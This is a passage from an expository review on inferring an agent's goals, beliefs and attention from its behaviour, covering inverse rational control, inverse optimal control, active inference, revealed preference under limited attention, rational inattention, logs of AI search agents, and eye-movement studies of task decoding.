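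The method also assumes the observer knows the doctor's starting beliefs. Suppose a doctor gives both errors equal weight but mistakenly thinks the patient above has a 30% chance of having the disease. By his estimate, declaring her healthy has an expected loss of 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, so he orders the test. An observer who uses the correct figure of 20% will wrongly conclude that he gives missing the disease a weight of at least 0.60, rather than 0.5.

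### Estimating mistaken beliefs and rewards together

*Inverse rational control* tries to estimate an agent's mistaken beliefs about the world as well as its reward. It assumes that the agent acts optimally given those beliefs. Xaq Pitkow, one of the method's developers, described the procedure in an interview with Cashin-Garbutt (2021), *Extracting rational thoughts from behaviour*. The researchers build a family of artificial agents, each behaving optimally for a different world, give them all the same task as the animal, and find which one behaves most like the animal.

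The family has parameters, θ, some of which describe what the agent wants and others how it thinks the world works. Wu and colleagues search for the best θ by repeating two steps until the estimate stops improving. They first use their current estimate of θ to work out what the agent probably believed at each moment. They then adjust θ to make the agent's actions more probable given those beliefs.

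Wu and colleagues tried this on a simulated animal looking for food in two boxes. Food appeared and disappeared at random, and a coloured light on each box gave an unreliable hint about whether there was any inside. The animal gained 1 for food, lost 0.3 for pressing a button to open a box, and lost 0.4 for moving between the boxes. Pressing the button also gave the animal information, because afterwards it knew that the box was empty. The researchers gave the animal false beliefs. For example, it thought food appeared in the first box with probability 0.20 per step, when the true figure was 0.15.

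From 5,000 time steps, the method recovered parameters close to the animal's own, but with errors that offset one another. The estimated animal expected food to appear more often and disappear less often than the original did, which should have made it open the boxes more. A higher estimated penalty for pressing the button cancelled this out. When Wu and colleagues simulated a new animal with the estimated parameters, it chose each action about as often as the original and spent about the same share of its time in each place. Two agents can therefore behave very similarly while differing in both what they believe and what they want. Wu and colleagues expect more data to reduce the errors.

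Later work extended the method to continuous movement. In the "firefly" task, a target flashes briefly on the ground in a virtual world, and the agent must steer to that spot and stop. The moving ground shows roughly how fast the agent is going but has no landmarks, so the agent must keep track of its own position. Daptardar, Schrater and Pitkow (2019), in *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, concede that estimating both the reward and the agent's model of the world is in general ill-posed, meaning that the data don't determine a single answer. They make the problem solvable by tightly restricting the family of models. In a one-dimensional version of the task, the true parameters fell within the 95% error bars in almost all cases. However, the parameters in both versions described how the agent thought it moved, not what it wanted.

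Kwon, Schrater and colleagues (2020), in a paper with the same title, let the observer see the agent's position and actions but not the agent's observations. They trained a neural network that takes θ as input and returns the best action for an agent with those parameters, so they didn't have to solve the task again for every candidate θ. To infer θ from a recorded agent, they sampled 50 possible versions of its private observations and adjusted θ to fit its actions across all of them. With 500 simulated trials, each 5 to 15 steps long, the estimates closely matched the true values for rewards and beliefs.

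The same group applied the method to an artificial neural network in *Rational thoughts in neural codes* (2020). They trained the network to forage, inferred its beliefs from its behaviour, and then, according to Pitkow, found the activity inside the network that encoded those beliefs. An observer who can see this internal activity can check an inferred belief against it as well as against behaviour.

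Kwon and colleagues present their simulations as preparation for animal data, but inferences about a real animal are harder to check because nobody knows the animal's actual goal. A study using a different method, *Inferring control objectives in a virtual balancing task in humans and monkeys*, addressed this problem by starting with people. The researchers modelled two ways of approaching a balancing task and identified which features of behaviour would distinguish them. They then told human subjects which approach to use, checked that these features identified it correctly, and applied the same test to monkeys. This is good evidence about the monkeys, but only if they were using one of the two approaches.

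Foraging experiments suggest that a model of an agent's choices must include more than rewards. In *Temporal Structure of Reward Availability and Sensory Uncertainty Modulate Allocation Dynamics*, researchers separately varied the timing of rewards and the reliability of the cues for three macaques. They concluded that the animals' choices depended on timing, uncertainty and the effort of acting, as well as on how often each place gave a reward. An analyst who considered only reward frequency could mistake the effect of an unclear cue for a preference between places.

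### Needing the light or liking it

An agent may go where it can see better because it needs the information or because it likes being there. *Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems disentangles perceptual uncertainty* (Straub, Koeppl and colleagues, 2023) tested whether an observer could tell the difference. Inverse optimal control is control engineers' name for much the same problem as IRL, usually with a cost to minimise instead of a reward to maximise.

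Their simulated agent has to reach a target in a dark room with a light. It senses its own position less accurately the further it is from the light, so it benefits from approaching the light first to find out where it is, then heading for the target. The parameter σ sets how quickly its sensing gets worse with distance, and c sets how much it likes being near the light for its own sake. Raising either one can produce the same detour.

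Straub and colleagues simulated 100 journeys by an agent with σ = 0.2 and c = 0, which went to the light purely for information. They compared two methods that were given only its path. A version of maximum causal entropy IRL, with no model of what the agent could see, identified the target correctly but attributed the detour to a desire to be in that part of the room. The new method, which tracks what the agent probably believed at each point, recovered values close to the true σ and c, and so correctly attributed the detour to poor visibility.

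They also tested both methods on four other partially observed tasks, using 100 random parameter sets per task and 50 simulated paths per set. The parameters were two costs and two kinds of noise, in the agent's movements and in its senses. The table shows the median error as a fraction of the true value.

| Task | With a model of perception | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching with a jointed arm | 0.11 | 0.93 |
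| Walking to a target | 0.31 | 1.99 |
| Swinging a pendulum | 0.12 | 2.21 |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 0.41 | 3.82 |

An observer who ignores what an agent can see will therefore often misjudge the agent badly, by nearly 400% in the last row. But the better method had only a few numbers to estimate, because Straub and colleagues supplied the form of the costs, the physics and the noise. They warn that with many more unknowns, several answers might fit equally well.

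Other researchers have relaxed some of these assumptions. *Inverse Decision Modeling* (2023) separates how an agent turns observations into beliefs from how it turns beliefs into actions, and allows both to depart from the ideal. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) does not assume that the cost of information is known. It gives the exact conditions under which some objective and some cost of information could together explain a series of choices, and estimates both. Economists call an agent that weighs such costs "rationally inattentive."

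### How well people and language models fit

Some evidence suggests that people treat looking as a limited resource. *Computational elements of natural vision* reviews an experiment in which people watched two places for a brief event. At first they divided their time equally. As they learned how long events lasted in each place, they spent more time watching the one where events were shorter and so easier to miss, even though their goal had not changed.

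People got slightly worse with practice when the events were long and easy to catch. A model could explain this only if it included a penalty for each switch of gaze, equivalent to about a 1.55% chance of detecting the event. In the easy conditions, people were giving up a little accuracy to make fewer eye movements. The estimated penalty was stable across people and conditions, and with it the model predicted how their looking changed from trial to trial without further adjustment. This is a much better test than a good fit to data used to fit the model.

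People also plan their eye movements ahead. In another experiment from the same review, participants searched an irregular shape for a hidden target and were allowed either one eye movement or two. When they had two, they chose the first with the second in mind, accepting a lower chance of finding the target immediately for a better chance overall. An observer who judged each eye movement by its immediate benefit would have thought the first was a poor choice.

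Language models may fit these assumptions less well. Okcu and colleagues studied GPT-OSS-20B in a grid with a key and a locked door, much like the one Arghal and colleagues used. They estimated the model's beliefs from its internal activity and its values from its moves. They then measured the *belief-action gap*, the value the model lost by not taking the best action given its estimated beliefs. The average gap was 0.467 when the model had to act at once and 0.268 when it reasoned first. In three cases they examined, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way but walked into it anyway. A method that assumes rationality could explain this only by inferring that the model prefers to walk into walls.

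Some of the gap may be measurement error. Even after the model had reasoned, the estimated values predicted only 45% of its moves in new situations, compared with 25% for guessing among the four directions. The estimated value of perfect information rose after reasoning, from 0.214 to 0.314, which could mean either that the model became less certain of its surroundings or that the researchers measured its certainty less accurately. Their readings of its location did become less accurate, dropping from 35% correct to 13%.

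An agent that is still learning its task poses a different problem, because its early choices may be poor by its own standard. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study an observer who watches such an agent improve. They prove that the observer can recover the agent's preferences under some assumptions about how it learns, but that no such guarantee is possible under others.

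### Active inference and curiosity

All of these methods assume that information is valuable only for what it helps the agent achieve. *Active inference*, a theory from neuroscience, does not. It describes an agent's goals as a probability distribution over outcomes, as *Active inference for action-unaware agents* (2025) sets out, in which the outcomes the agent wants have high probability. In the usual version, the agent scores a plan roughly as follows:

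score = expected information gain + expected log-probability of the outcomes under its preferences.

The first term rewards the agent for reducing its uncertainty and the second for getting what it wants. How much it will give up to learn something therefore depends on how strongly it prefers some outcomes to others. Suppose it can either take the outcome it prefers, or accept the other outcome and learn the answer to a fifty-fifty question. The answer is worth ln 2, or about 0.69. If the agent's preferences give the two outcomes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the preferred outcome is worth ln 9, or about 2.20, more than the other, and the agent takes it. If the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, the difference is only 0.41, and the agent chooses to learn the answer.

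*Active Inference* (2026) illustrates this with a maze. One arm contains cheese and the other gives an electric shock. Each arm is equally likely to have the cheese, and a cue elsewhere in the maze shows which one does. The agent can't leave an arm once it enters. It plans only one step ahead, so it can't foresee that the cue would help it find the cheese. It visits the cue anyway because it values information for its own sake. An agent with no curiosity would also visit the cue if it could plan two steps ahead, because knowing where the cheese is lets it avoid the shock. An observer who saw only the visit couldn't tell which kind of agent it was.

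Curiosity changes what an observer can conclude from a purchase. Suppose that the agent in the guessing game values knowing the answer at k for its own sake, in addition to any winnings. A perfect look is worth S/2 + k to it. If the agent pays 3 for the look, the stake S is at least 6 − 2k, and if it refuses to pay 5, S is at most 10 − 2k. When k is 1, S lies between 4 and 8. When k is 3, S lies between 0 and 4, so the agent might have paid for the look even if a correct guess earned nothing.

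An observer who doesn't know k can't set a lower limit, because enough curiosity could explain any payment. The upper limit of 10 still holds as long as the agent doesn't dislike knowing the answer, since curiosity would only have made it more willing to pay. When an agent might be curious, an observer can therefore learn more about its stake from what it declines to look at than from what it pays to see.

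## Did the agent reject an option or never notice it?

An agent that refuses to pay to inspect an option has at least noticed the offer. But when a coding agent doesn't open a file, or a shopper leaves a product on the shelf, an observer often can't tell whether they decided against it or never knew it was there.

Revealed preference, economists' standard rule for inferring what people want, ignores whether a person noticed the options she didn't choose. It assumes that anyone who chooses x when y is also available prefers x to y. Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012), in *Revealed Attention*, show how this fails for someone who reads only the first page of search results. She picks x, the item she likes best on that page, and never learns that the second page lists y, which she would have liked more. Her choice shows that she prefers x to the rest of the first page, but nothing about how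 she ranks y.

People miss better options even when their goal is clear. In the lecture slides *Bounded Rationality I*, Dean (2022) describes an experiment in which 22 people chose among sums written in words, such as "four plus eight minus four", each worth its total in money. With 10 short sums to choose from, they missed the most valuable one 7% of the time. With 40 long sums, they missed it 65% of the time, because they either never got to it or added it up wrongly. An observer who applied the standard rule would conclude that they often preferred less money.

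A theory that allows for unnoticed options can explain too much. As Dean points out, any choices are consistent with an agent that likes everything equally and considers only the option it picks. To learn anything about preferences, the observer needs either an assumption about the agent's consideration sets or additional data.

### Removing an option

Masatlioglu and colleagues assume that removing an option the agent hadn't noticed doesn't change which options it considers. If S is the set of available options and Γ(S) is the consideration set, then

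if y is not in Γ(S), Γ(S without y) = Γ(S).

This fits a shopper who doesn't know that y exists, since she can't react when it disappears. It also fits one who considers only the three cheapest suppliers, or who decides in advance which products are worth examining.

Under this assumption, if an agent chooses x from a set that contains y, and removing y changes its choice, then it prefers x to y. If it had not noticed y, it would have considered the same options after the removal and chosen x again. So it must have noticed y and chosen x over it.

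Suppose an agent chooses x from {x, y, z}, x from {x, y}, y from {y, z} and z from {x, z}. Under the standard rule these choices contradict each other, because the first shows that x beats z and the last shows that z beats x. Under the new rule, the observer compares the same two choices and sees that removing y changed the outcome from x to z. The agent therefore noticed y and prefers x to it. The position of z remains open, because two different accounts fit all four choices:

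| | Account 1 | Account 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Preference, best first | z, x, y | x, y, z |
| Considers from {x, y, z} | x, y | x, y, z |
| Considers from {x, y} | x, y | x, y |
| Considers from {y, z} | y | y, z |
| Considers from {x, z} | x, z | z |

In the first account, the agent likes z best but overlooks it twice. In the second, it likes z least and picks it over x only because it overlooks x. In both accounts, the agent prefers x to y. Masatlioglu and colleagues prove that their rule, extended so that x ranks above z whenever x ranks above y and y ranks above z, recovers everything that choices can reveal about preferences under their assumption. The rule can also reveal inattention. If x ranks above y and the agent later picks y when x is available, the agent can't have noticed x.

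The rule can even reveal a preference that the agent's purchases seem to contradict. In another of their examples, a shopper visits only the first aisle of a supermarket, which has room for two products. When the shop has x, y, z and t, this aisle holds y and z, and she picks z. When y sells out, x takes its place and she picks x. When z also sells out, t takes its place and she picks t. The first change in her choice shows that she prefers z to y, and the second shows that she prefers x to z, so she prefers x to y. Yet she never buys x while the shop has y, because x and y come in boxes too big to share the aisle and y gets the space.

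The assumption that removing an unnoticed option doesn't change what the agent notices can fail when a page of results refills. Suppose an agent skips the third of ten results on a page without reading it. If an experimenter removes that result, the eleventh moves onto the page, and the agent may notice it and choose it. An observer would then wrongly conclude from the changed choice that the agent had considered the third result and rejected it. Leaving the third place blank would avoid this, unless the gap affected where the agent looked.

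### The trouble with consistent agents

Suppose a diner orders fish whenever it is on the menu, lamb if there is no fish, and pasta if there is neither. Removing a dish she didn't order never changes her choice, so the new rule never applies. She may prefer fish to lamb, or she may notice only the dish she orders. Under this model, her choices therefore reveal none of her preferences, and the same is true of any perfectly consistent agent.

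In *Revealed Preference Analysis Under Limited Attention*, Freer and Nosratabadi (2023) measured how much this matters in practice by reanalysing an experiment with 113 students at Waseda University in Japan. Each student made 20 choices from menus of two to eight payment plans, drawn from a set of ten. Each plan split 2,400 yen differently across payments after one, three and five months. The model fitted every student's choices but recovered no preferences for 63% of the students. About half of this group were perfectly consistent, and the rest were inconsistent but not in the particular way the rule requires.

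Freer and Nosratabadi amend the model by assuming that people always consider at least two options when two or more are available. Masatlioglu and colleagues had suggested this, but they relied on seeing a choice from every possible pair, which with ten plans means 45 choices from pairs alone. Freer and Nosratabadi worked out what an observer can infer from fewer choices. Suppose someone chooses x from {x, z}, x from {x, y, w} and y from {y, w}. These choices are consistent, so an observer using the original model can't infer any preferences from them. Under the amendment, the choices from pairs show that the person prefers x to z and y to w. The choice from three options shows that they prefer x to at least one of y and w. If they prefer x to y, they must also prefer x to w, because they prefer y to w. So they prefer x to w in either case.

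They also tried higher minimums, up to all eight plans on the largest menu. For comparison, they used two methods to simulate people who chose at random.

| Minimum number of plans considered | Students whose choices fit | Random choosers who fit | Average share of preferences recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (original model) | 100% | 88–96% | 1% |
| 2 | 99% | 35–46% | 20% |
| 3 | 88% | 17–24% | 35% |
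| 4 | 69% | 1–2% | 44% |
| 8 (full attention) | 34% | 0% | 63% |

The last column gives the average share of the 45 possible comparisons between plans that each assumption recovers. Assuming that students considered at least two plans recovers about a third as much as assuming full attention, although each average covers only the students who fitted that assumption, and only a minority fitted full attention. The two-plan minimum excludes hardly any students but more than half of the random choosers. The original model fits every student, but it also fits nearly all random choosers, so its fit with the students is little evidence for it.

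With the amendment, the recovered preferences are only as reliable as the assumption, and an agent can satisfy the assumption without comparing any options. Dean notes that someone who always searches in the same order and takes the first acceptable option behaves exactly like someone maximising a preference. A coding agent that opened the first suitable file in alphabetical order would fit every row of the table, and the observer would wrongly infer that it prefers files whose names come early in the alphabet.

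Masatlioglu and colleagues also suggest collecting other data, such as eye movements or records of which web pages a shopper visited. If such a record shows that the agent considered y before choosing x, the observer doesn't have to remove y to learn this.

### When attention varies

The same agent may notice different options on different days. In *A Random Attention Model*, Cattaneo, Ma and colleagues (2017) therefore infer preferences from how often an agent chooses each option. They assume that removing an option can't make the agent less likely to consider any particular set of the remaining ones. If the agent chooses *a* less often once *b* is gone, it must prefer *a* to *b*. It should consider *a* without *b* at least as often as before, so the lost choices must come from occasions when it considered both and picked *a*.

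Their example is a customer who likes product c best, then a, then b, and who shops on several devices and two search engines. With all three products available, she buys a 50% of the time. Without b, she buys a only 15% of the time, because c moves up the list and she sees it more often. An observer using the new rule would correctly infer that she prefers a to b, and would draw no conclusion about where c ranks. Another model of attention, which gives each possible consideration set a fixed weight, fits her purchases perfectly but ranks c last. An observer whose theory of attention fits the choices well can still have the wrong theory, and can mistake an agent's favourite option for its least favourite.

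### Overlooking things on purpose

An agent may also overlook something because looking carefully wasn't worth the effort, as in the theory of rational inattention that Christopher Sims pioneered. In that case, what the agent overlooks is evidence of what it cares about.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, a monograph by Vikram Krishnamurthy, explains how to test for this when the observer can see neither the agent's observations nor their cost. The agent faces several decision problems, indexed by m. In each problem, it receives imperfect information about the true state x, then takes an action a. The observer sees both the true state and the action, and after enough repetitions knows how often the agent takes each action in each state. The observer doesn't know the utility r_m(x, a) that the agent gets from each action or the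 cost z_m of its attention.

Andrew Caplin and Mark Dean found the two conditions that such an agent's behaviour must meet. The first is called *no improving action switches*. For every action a that the agent takes in problem m, and every alternative b,

Σ p_m(x | a) r_m(x, a) ≥ Σ p_m(x | a) r_m(x, b).

The sums run over the states, and p_m(x | a) is how often the state is x when the agent takes action a. In words, the agent couldn't have done better by switching to b every time it took a.

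The second condition is *no improving attention cycles*. Let R(m, l) be the utility, before the cost of attention, that the agent could expect in problem m if it paid the kind of attention it pays in problem l. Then for any cycle of problems 1, 2, …, k,

R(1, 1) + R(2, 2) + … + R(k, k) ≥ R(1, 2) + R(2, 3) + … + R(k, 1).

In words, the agent couldn't raise its total utility by reassigning its attention among the problems. The cost of attention drops out because reassigning the same attention leaves the total cost unchanged. Krishnamurthy uses an equivalent version that compares two problems at a time and puts the costs back in:

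R(m, m) − z_m ≥ R(m, l) − z_l.

Both conditions reduce to linear inequalities in the unknown utilities and costs, so a computer can check whether any values satisfy them all. If none do, the agent isn't rationally inattentive. Otherwise, the result is the whole set of utilities and costs that do, since they all explain the behaviour equally well.

Suppose a coding agent reviews changes to a payment system and to a website, and half the changes in each contain a bug. It judges 90% of the payment changes correctly but only 60% of the website changes, and in both projects it misses bugs as often as it raises false alarms. A correct judgement is worth P for payments and W for the website, and a wrong one is worth nothing. The first condition holds as long as P and W aren't negative, since the agent is right more than half the time. Swapping its attention between the projects would earn 0.6P +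 0.9W instead of 0.9P + 0.6W. The second condition rules out any gain from this swap, so P must be at least as large as W, which means the agent cares at least as much about judging payment changes correctly as it does about website changes.

The version with costs also puts bounds on the cost of the extra care. That care must be worthwhile for payments but not for the website, so its cost lies between 0.3W and 0.3P. If P is 10 and W is 2, the cost is between 0.6 and 3.

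This inference assumes that attention takes the same effort in both projects. If website bugs are harder to find, the agent could do worse there even if it cares just as much. The observer also needs at least two problems, because the second condition is a comparison between problems. As in inverse reinforcement learning, an objective that values everything at zero always fits, so P = W = 0 works as well as P = 10 and W = 2. Krishnamurthy excludes this solution by requiring every inequality to hold by some minimum margin. He also warns that when both the utilities and the effort of attention are unknown, arbitrary combinations of the two can pass the test.

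In *Rationally Inattentive Inverse Reinforcement Learning Explains YouTube Commenting Behavior*, Hoiles, Krishnamurthy and Pattanayak (2019) applied these ideas to a large set of YouTube videos. They grouped the videos by category and, separately, by what viewers could see beforehand, such as the thumbnail and description. They treated the users of each group, about 3,500 people, as a single agent. The state was a video's popularity, measured by its view count, and the action was how much people commented and whether they liked or disliked the video. They also restricted the cost of attention to a particular formula from information theory, which makes the test harder to pass.

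Most groups behaved as rationally inattentive agents would, and the estimated utilities could predict their later behaviour. Hoiles and colleagues conclude that users prefer to comment on videos they perceive as popular. This may partly reflect exposure, since more people see a popular video and can comment on it. Passing the test also doesn't show that any individual user weighed the effort of paying attention against the benefit, because each agent in the analysis was a group of users.

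### What AI search agents see and what they open

Economists usually have to infer what an agent noticed, but the log of an AI search agent records at least part of it. *Where Scientific Search Agents Fail* (Li and Zhao, 2026) examines such logs for 540 questions, each of which required the agent to find a particular scientific paper. It distinguishes *exposure*, where the target paper appeared in a list of results shown to the agent, from *inspection*, where the agent searched for evidence inside that paper.

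Researchers compared five search policies. One told the agent to search with the whole question, and another told it to write short keyword queries. A third, called read-first, also used keyword queries, but if the agent tried to search again or answer without inspecting any of the latest results, the software made it inspect the highest-ranked paper it hadn't yet tried.

| Outcome | Whole question | Keywords | Keywords, read first |
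|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 96 | 133 | 133 |
| Wrong, target inspected | 44 | 66 | 71 |
| Wrong, target shown but not inspected | 67 | 277 | 273 |
| Wrong, target neither shown nor inspected | 333 | 64 | 62 |

A technical error left one read-first question without a record. The remaining two policies, which rewrote the question in other ways, gave results close to those for keywords.

With keyword searching, the agent saw the target listed on 88% of questions, up from 38%, but accuracy rose only from 17.8% to 24.6%. The most common failure changed from never seeing the paper to seeing it listed and not opening it. In 64 of the 407 wrong answers from keyword searching, the agent never saw the target listed. An observer who counted every paper in the database as available would still apply the standard rule to all 407 and conclude that the agent preferred some other paper, or none, to the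 target each time, even though its task was to find the target.

The 277 cases in which the target appeared but the agent didn't inspect it are harder to interpret. The agent always took at least one more action after the target appeared, so it had some opportunity to respond. But 167 of these searches ended because the agent reached a limit on text or turns, and it might otherwise have opened the target later. The target's position in the list also seems to matter. The agent went on to inspect 53% of targets that first appeared among the top five results, but only 21% of those that first appeared below fiftieth place. This resembles the shopper who reads only the first page. However, Li and Zhao caution that they didn't control the ranking. The search engine may have put the targets that best matched the query at the top, and the agent may have opened them because they matched well.

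A log of opened papers can omit options that the agent considered, and even the one it chose. With keyword searching, the agent inspected the target on 191 questions and got 66 of those wrong, leaving 125 correct answers. It gave 133 correct answers in all, so on eight questions it correctly chose a paper it had never inspected.

The read-first rule increased the number of inspections by 27%, but the number of questions on which the agent inspected the target rose only from 191 to 199. The agent answered the same number of questions correctly, since 60 answers became correct and 60 became wrong. Li and Zhao ran each policy only once per question, so chance may explain many of these changes. The software forced 1,720 of the 5,198 inspections, and an observer inferring the agent's goals from a log that didn't mark them would attribute the experimenters' choices to the agent.

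Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *Similar Accuracy, Unequal Evidence*, found a similar gap on the open web. They gave an agent built on GPT-5.4 the same 100 difficult questions with each of three commercial search services. The results pages contained enough information to answer 30 questions with one service and 16 with each of the others. With each service, the agent opened a page that was the source of that information on only three questions. Selvam and Ghosh note that it could sometimes answer correctly from the summary in the results. In one case, though, a summary listed the five relevant seasons that Blake Shelton had won on television, while others nearby repeated his nine lifetime wins. The agent answered "nine" without opening any pages. The right information was in its input, but we can't tell from the log whether the agent considered and rejected the list of five or overlooked it.

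An observer who can rerun a search agent could apply the removal rule to it. Suppose the agent often answers with paper x and leaves paper y unopened. The observer would delete y from the results, without letting another paper take its place, and rerun the search many times. If the agent now chose x less often, the random attention model would imply that it had sometimes considered y and preferred x. If it chose x just as often or more often, the observer still wouldn't know whether it had rejected y or missed it. The test would often be inconclusive in this way, because removing a rival usually makes an option more popular.

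## How accurately have goals been read from looking and exploring?

An observer who infers an unfamiliar agent's goal usually cannot check the guess. Psychologists can make it checkable by assigning someone a goal, recording what that person does, and asking another person or a program to infer the goal. The share of correct guesses has to be compared with chance, which is 50% for two equally common goals and 25% for four.

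### Watching people explore

In *Seeing and understanding epistemic actions*, Croom, Zhou and Firestone (2023) filmed 16 people shaking a closed box to find out what was in it. Players had to say whether the box held 5 or 15 coins in one round, and whether it held a ball or a cube in the other. A hundred other people then watched silent videos that didn't show the players' faces. They saw both rounds by the same player and had to say which was which. They were right 76.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

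The viewers might have been responding to the box's contents rather than the player's goal, since a pile of coins moves differently from a single cube. To rule this out, the researchers filmed new players with the same 20 small cubes in the box in both rounds. They told the players that the box held 15, 20 or 25 objects in the number round, and spheres, cubes or cylinders in the shape round. The rounds now differed only in what the player was trying to learn, and viewers were still right 63.7% of the time. Most of the drop from 76.2% probably came from giving the players a harder puzzle, since viewers scored 65.9% in another experiment with a similarly hard puzzle but different contents in each round.

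Only 4 of the 18 players in that experiment got both answers right, yet viewers beat chance even with players who got both wrong. The players' movements revealed their goals because players often shook the box up and down to judge number and tilted it from side to side to judge shape.

Viewers could also partly infer the players' goals without a list of options. When the researchers asked another group why people were shaking the boxes, 75% mentioned getting information. After learning that the players were guessing the contents, 74% mentioned number or shape, and they named the right property for a video more often than the wrong one.

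The main experiments let viewers compare two videos of the same person. Droop and Bramley (2022), in *Inferring epistemic intention in simulated physical microworlds*, made the task harder by showing one video at a time. In each 45-second clip, a player dragged balls around a touchscreen to find out either which of two balls was heavier or whether the two attracted or repelled each other. The 110 observers named the right goal 60.1% of the time, and chance was again 50%.

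Droop and Bramley also varied how informative the players' actions were. They calculated how much an ideal observer could have learned from the balls' movements about the property the player was testing, and chose clips from the two extremes. Observers were right 66.4% of the time on the most informative clips and 54.3% on the least informative.

Observers correctly recognised 67.2% of force tests and 53.4% of mass tests. This difference comes entirely from their tendency to answer "force", which they did 57% of the time. Guessing "force" at that rate, regardless of the clip, would score 57% on force clips and 43% on mass clips, and the observers beat both figures by about 10 points. Several said they chose mass because the player hadn't tested for force, which is sound reasoning only if the player must have had one of the two goals.

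The explorer's existing knowledge also complicates the inference. In *From information-seeking actions (and their costs)*, Aboody and Jara-Ettinger (2020) had 40 adults watch an explorer decide whether to collect a map before searching an island for treasure. The adults judged how much the explorer knew about the treasure's location and how much the explorer thought the map would reveal. These judgments are difficult because ignorant agents skip information that takes too much effort to get, and knowledgeable agents often check what they already know if checking is easy.

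Suppose the treasure is worth 10, there are two places to dig, and the explorer can dig only once. An accurate map is worth 5 to an explorer who has no idea which place is right, and 1 to an explorer who is 90% sure. Both collect the map if it costs 0.5, and neither does if it costs 8. Their choices differ only when the cost is between 1 and 5, so an observer who doesn't know the cost can learn almost nothing from the choice.

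The adults seem to have reasoned this way. Their judgements correlated at 0.86 with a model of an explorer who weighs information against its cost, although this measures agreement with the model, not how often they were right. In *The price of knowledge*, Aboody, Zhou and Jara-Ettinger found that four- and five-year-olds also consider the cost of exploring when they judge what someone knows or wants to know.

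### The dispute over Yarbus

In 1967 the Soviet psychologist Alfred Yarbus published recordings of eye movements over a painting under seven different instructions, such as to estimate the wealth of the people in it or to remember their clothes. The paths looked very different, and many researchers concluded that an observer could tell a person's task from them. But Yarbus had only one participant, as *Advancing eye movement analysis through compositional modeling* points out, and let him look for three minutes each time. It is also easier to show that a task changes where one person looks than to infer the task from a short recording of someone else.

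In 2012, Greene, Liu and Wolfe tried to infer people's tasks from their eye movements. Participants looked at photographs to memorise them, judge the decade they came from, or judge the ages or wealth of the people in them. A program given summary figures, such as the number and average length of fixations, picked the right task 25.9% of the time, against 25% for chance, according to a review of such attempts in *Convolutional neural networks can decode eye movement data* (Cole, Kuntzelman and colleagues, 2021). People who were shown the eye movements drawn over the photographs also did no better than chance, according to *Human classifier* (Bahle, Mills and Dodd, 2017).

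In *Defending Yarbus*, Borji and Itti (2014) reanalysed Greene's recordings with a different type of classifier, added information about where in the picture people had looked, and identified the task 34.1% of the time. They also recorded 21 new people looking at 15 scenes with Yarbus's seven questions in mind, and identified the question 24.2% of the time, against 14.3% for chance. Both results are reliably above chance, but the classifiers were still wrong far more often than right. Another team reached 59.6% on Greene's recordings by modelling how the gaze moved between clusters of fixations. The recordings therefore did contain information about the task, which the first analysis had lost by averaging.

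High scores don't always carry over to new data. One method in Cole and colleagues' review distinguished three tasks with 84% accuracy on its developers' recordings, but did no better than chance on recordings made by Cole's team. The team's own neural network used almost raw recordings to classify whether students were searching a scene for a letter, memorising it or rating how pleasant it was. Its accuracy was 53% with 124 students, and 54% when the team retrained the same design on 77 others, where chance was 33%. It was least accurate at identifying memorising, which it confused with both of the other tasks, perhaps because all three can call for the same eye movements.

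A person's habits can also obscure the task. In *The role of eye movements in perceiving vehicle speed and time-to-arrival*, a program correctly identified the participant from their gaze 31% of the time, against 9% for chance, but it identified the task above chance for only 2 of the 14 participants.

Untrained people can recognise some tasks from eye movements. Bahle and colleagues showed 110 students recordings of where someone looked while searching, memorising or rating. The students recognised searching up to 62% of the time when the fixations appeared on a black background, against 33% for chance. This fell to 45% when the fixations appeared on the original scene, so the scene seems to have distracted them. However, all the search recordings came from one person, and other people's searches may be harder to recognise.

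### What a reader wants to know

The best results come from studies of reading. Yevgeni Berzak's group at the Technion in Israel used recordings of 360 people reading newspaper articles one paragraph at a time. Half the readers saw a question before each paragraph and read to find the answer. The others saw the question only afterwards, so they had to read for general understanding.

Shubi, Hadar and Berzak (2024), in *Decoding Reading Goals from Eye Movements*, tested whether a program could use a person's eye movements over a single paragraph to tell if they were looking for an answer. The best of 12 models combined a language model's representation of the text with details of every fixation, and was right 90.3% of the time, against 50% for chance. Reading speed alone gave 59%, because people looking for an answer read faster. Ten of the other models scored between 52% and 67% using the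 same recordings, so a weak result may be due more to the model than to the reader.

Each person did only one kind of reading throughout, so a model could score well on a reader from its training data by recognising them. That can't explain the main result, since the best model was 88.2% accurate when both the reader and the paragraph were new. It may have helped with the early predictions, because nearly half of the recordings in that test came from readers who had appeared in training. Accuracy there was 77.6% after the first 5% of fixations, about a second and a half of reading, and 84.9% halfway through.

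Inferring what someone wants to find out is harder than detecting that they are looking for an answer. Hadar, Shubi and colleagues (2025) attempted the harder problem in *Decoding Open-Ended Information Seeking Goals from Eye Movements in Reading*, with the 180 readers who had seen a question in advance. Each paragraph had three possible questions. The answers to two depended on the same passage, which averaged 32 words, and the answer to the third depended on a different passage.

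| What the model had to identify | Best model | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Which of the three questions | 49.3% | 33.0% |
| Which passage the question was about | 70.9% | 55.3% |
| Which of two questions about the same passage | 57.3% | 49.9% |

Chance is above 50% in the second row because one of the passages goes with two of the three questions. The last row is the hardest test, because readers with either question should slow down over the same few sentences. The model still did somewhat better than chance. Across all the tests, it seemed to rely mainly on the order in which the eyes reached the words. Choosing the question most similar to the words a reader spent longest on didn't work, because one person's reading times over a single paragraph are too noisy.

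Goals were easiest to infer for people who lingered on the relevant passage and hurried through the rest. This agrees with Droop and Bramley's finding that informative play is easier to recognise. Both findings suggest that people reveal more about their goals when they investigate efficiently.

Hadar and colleagues also asked language models to write the reader's question without a list to choose from. The models did fairly well on paragraphs they had seen in training with other readers, but much worse on new ones. Eye movements still helped on most measures, but on two measures of similarity to the true question, none of the models' attempts on new paragraphs scored as high as a wrong question a person had written about the same passage.

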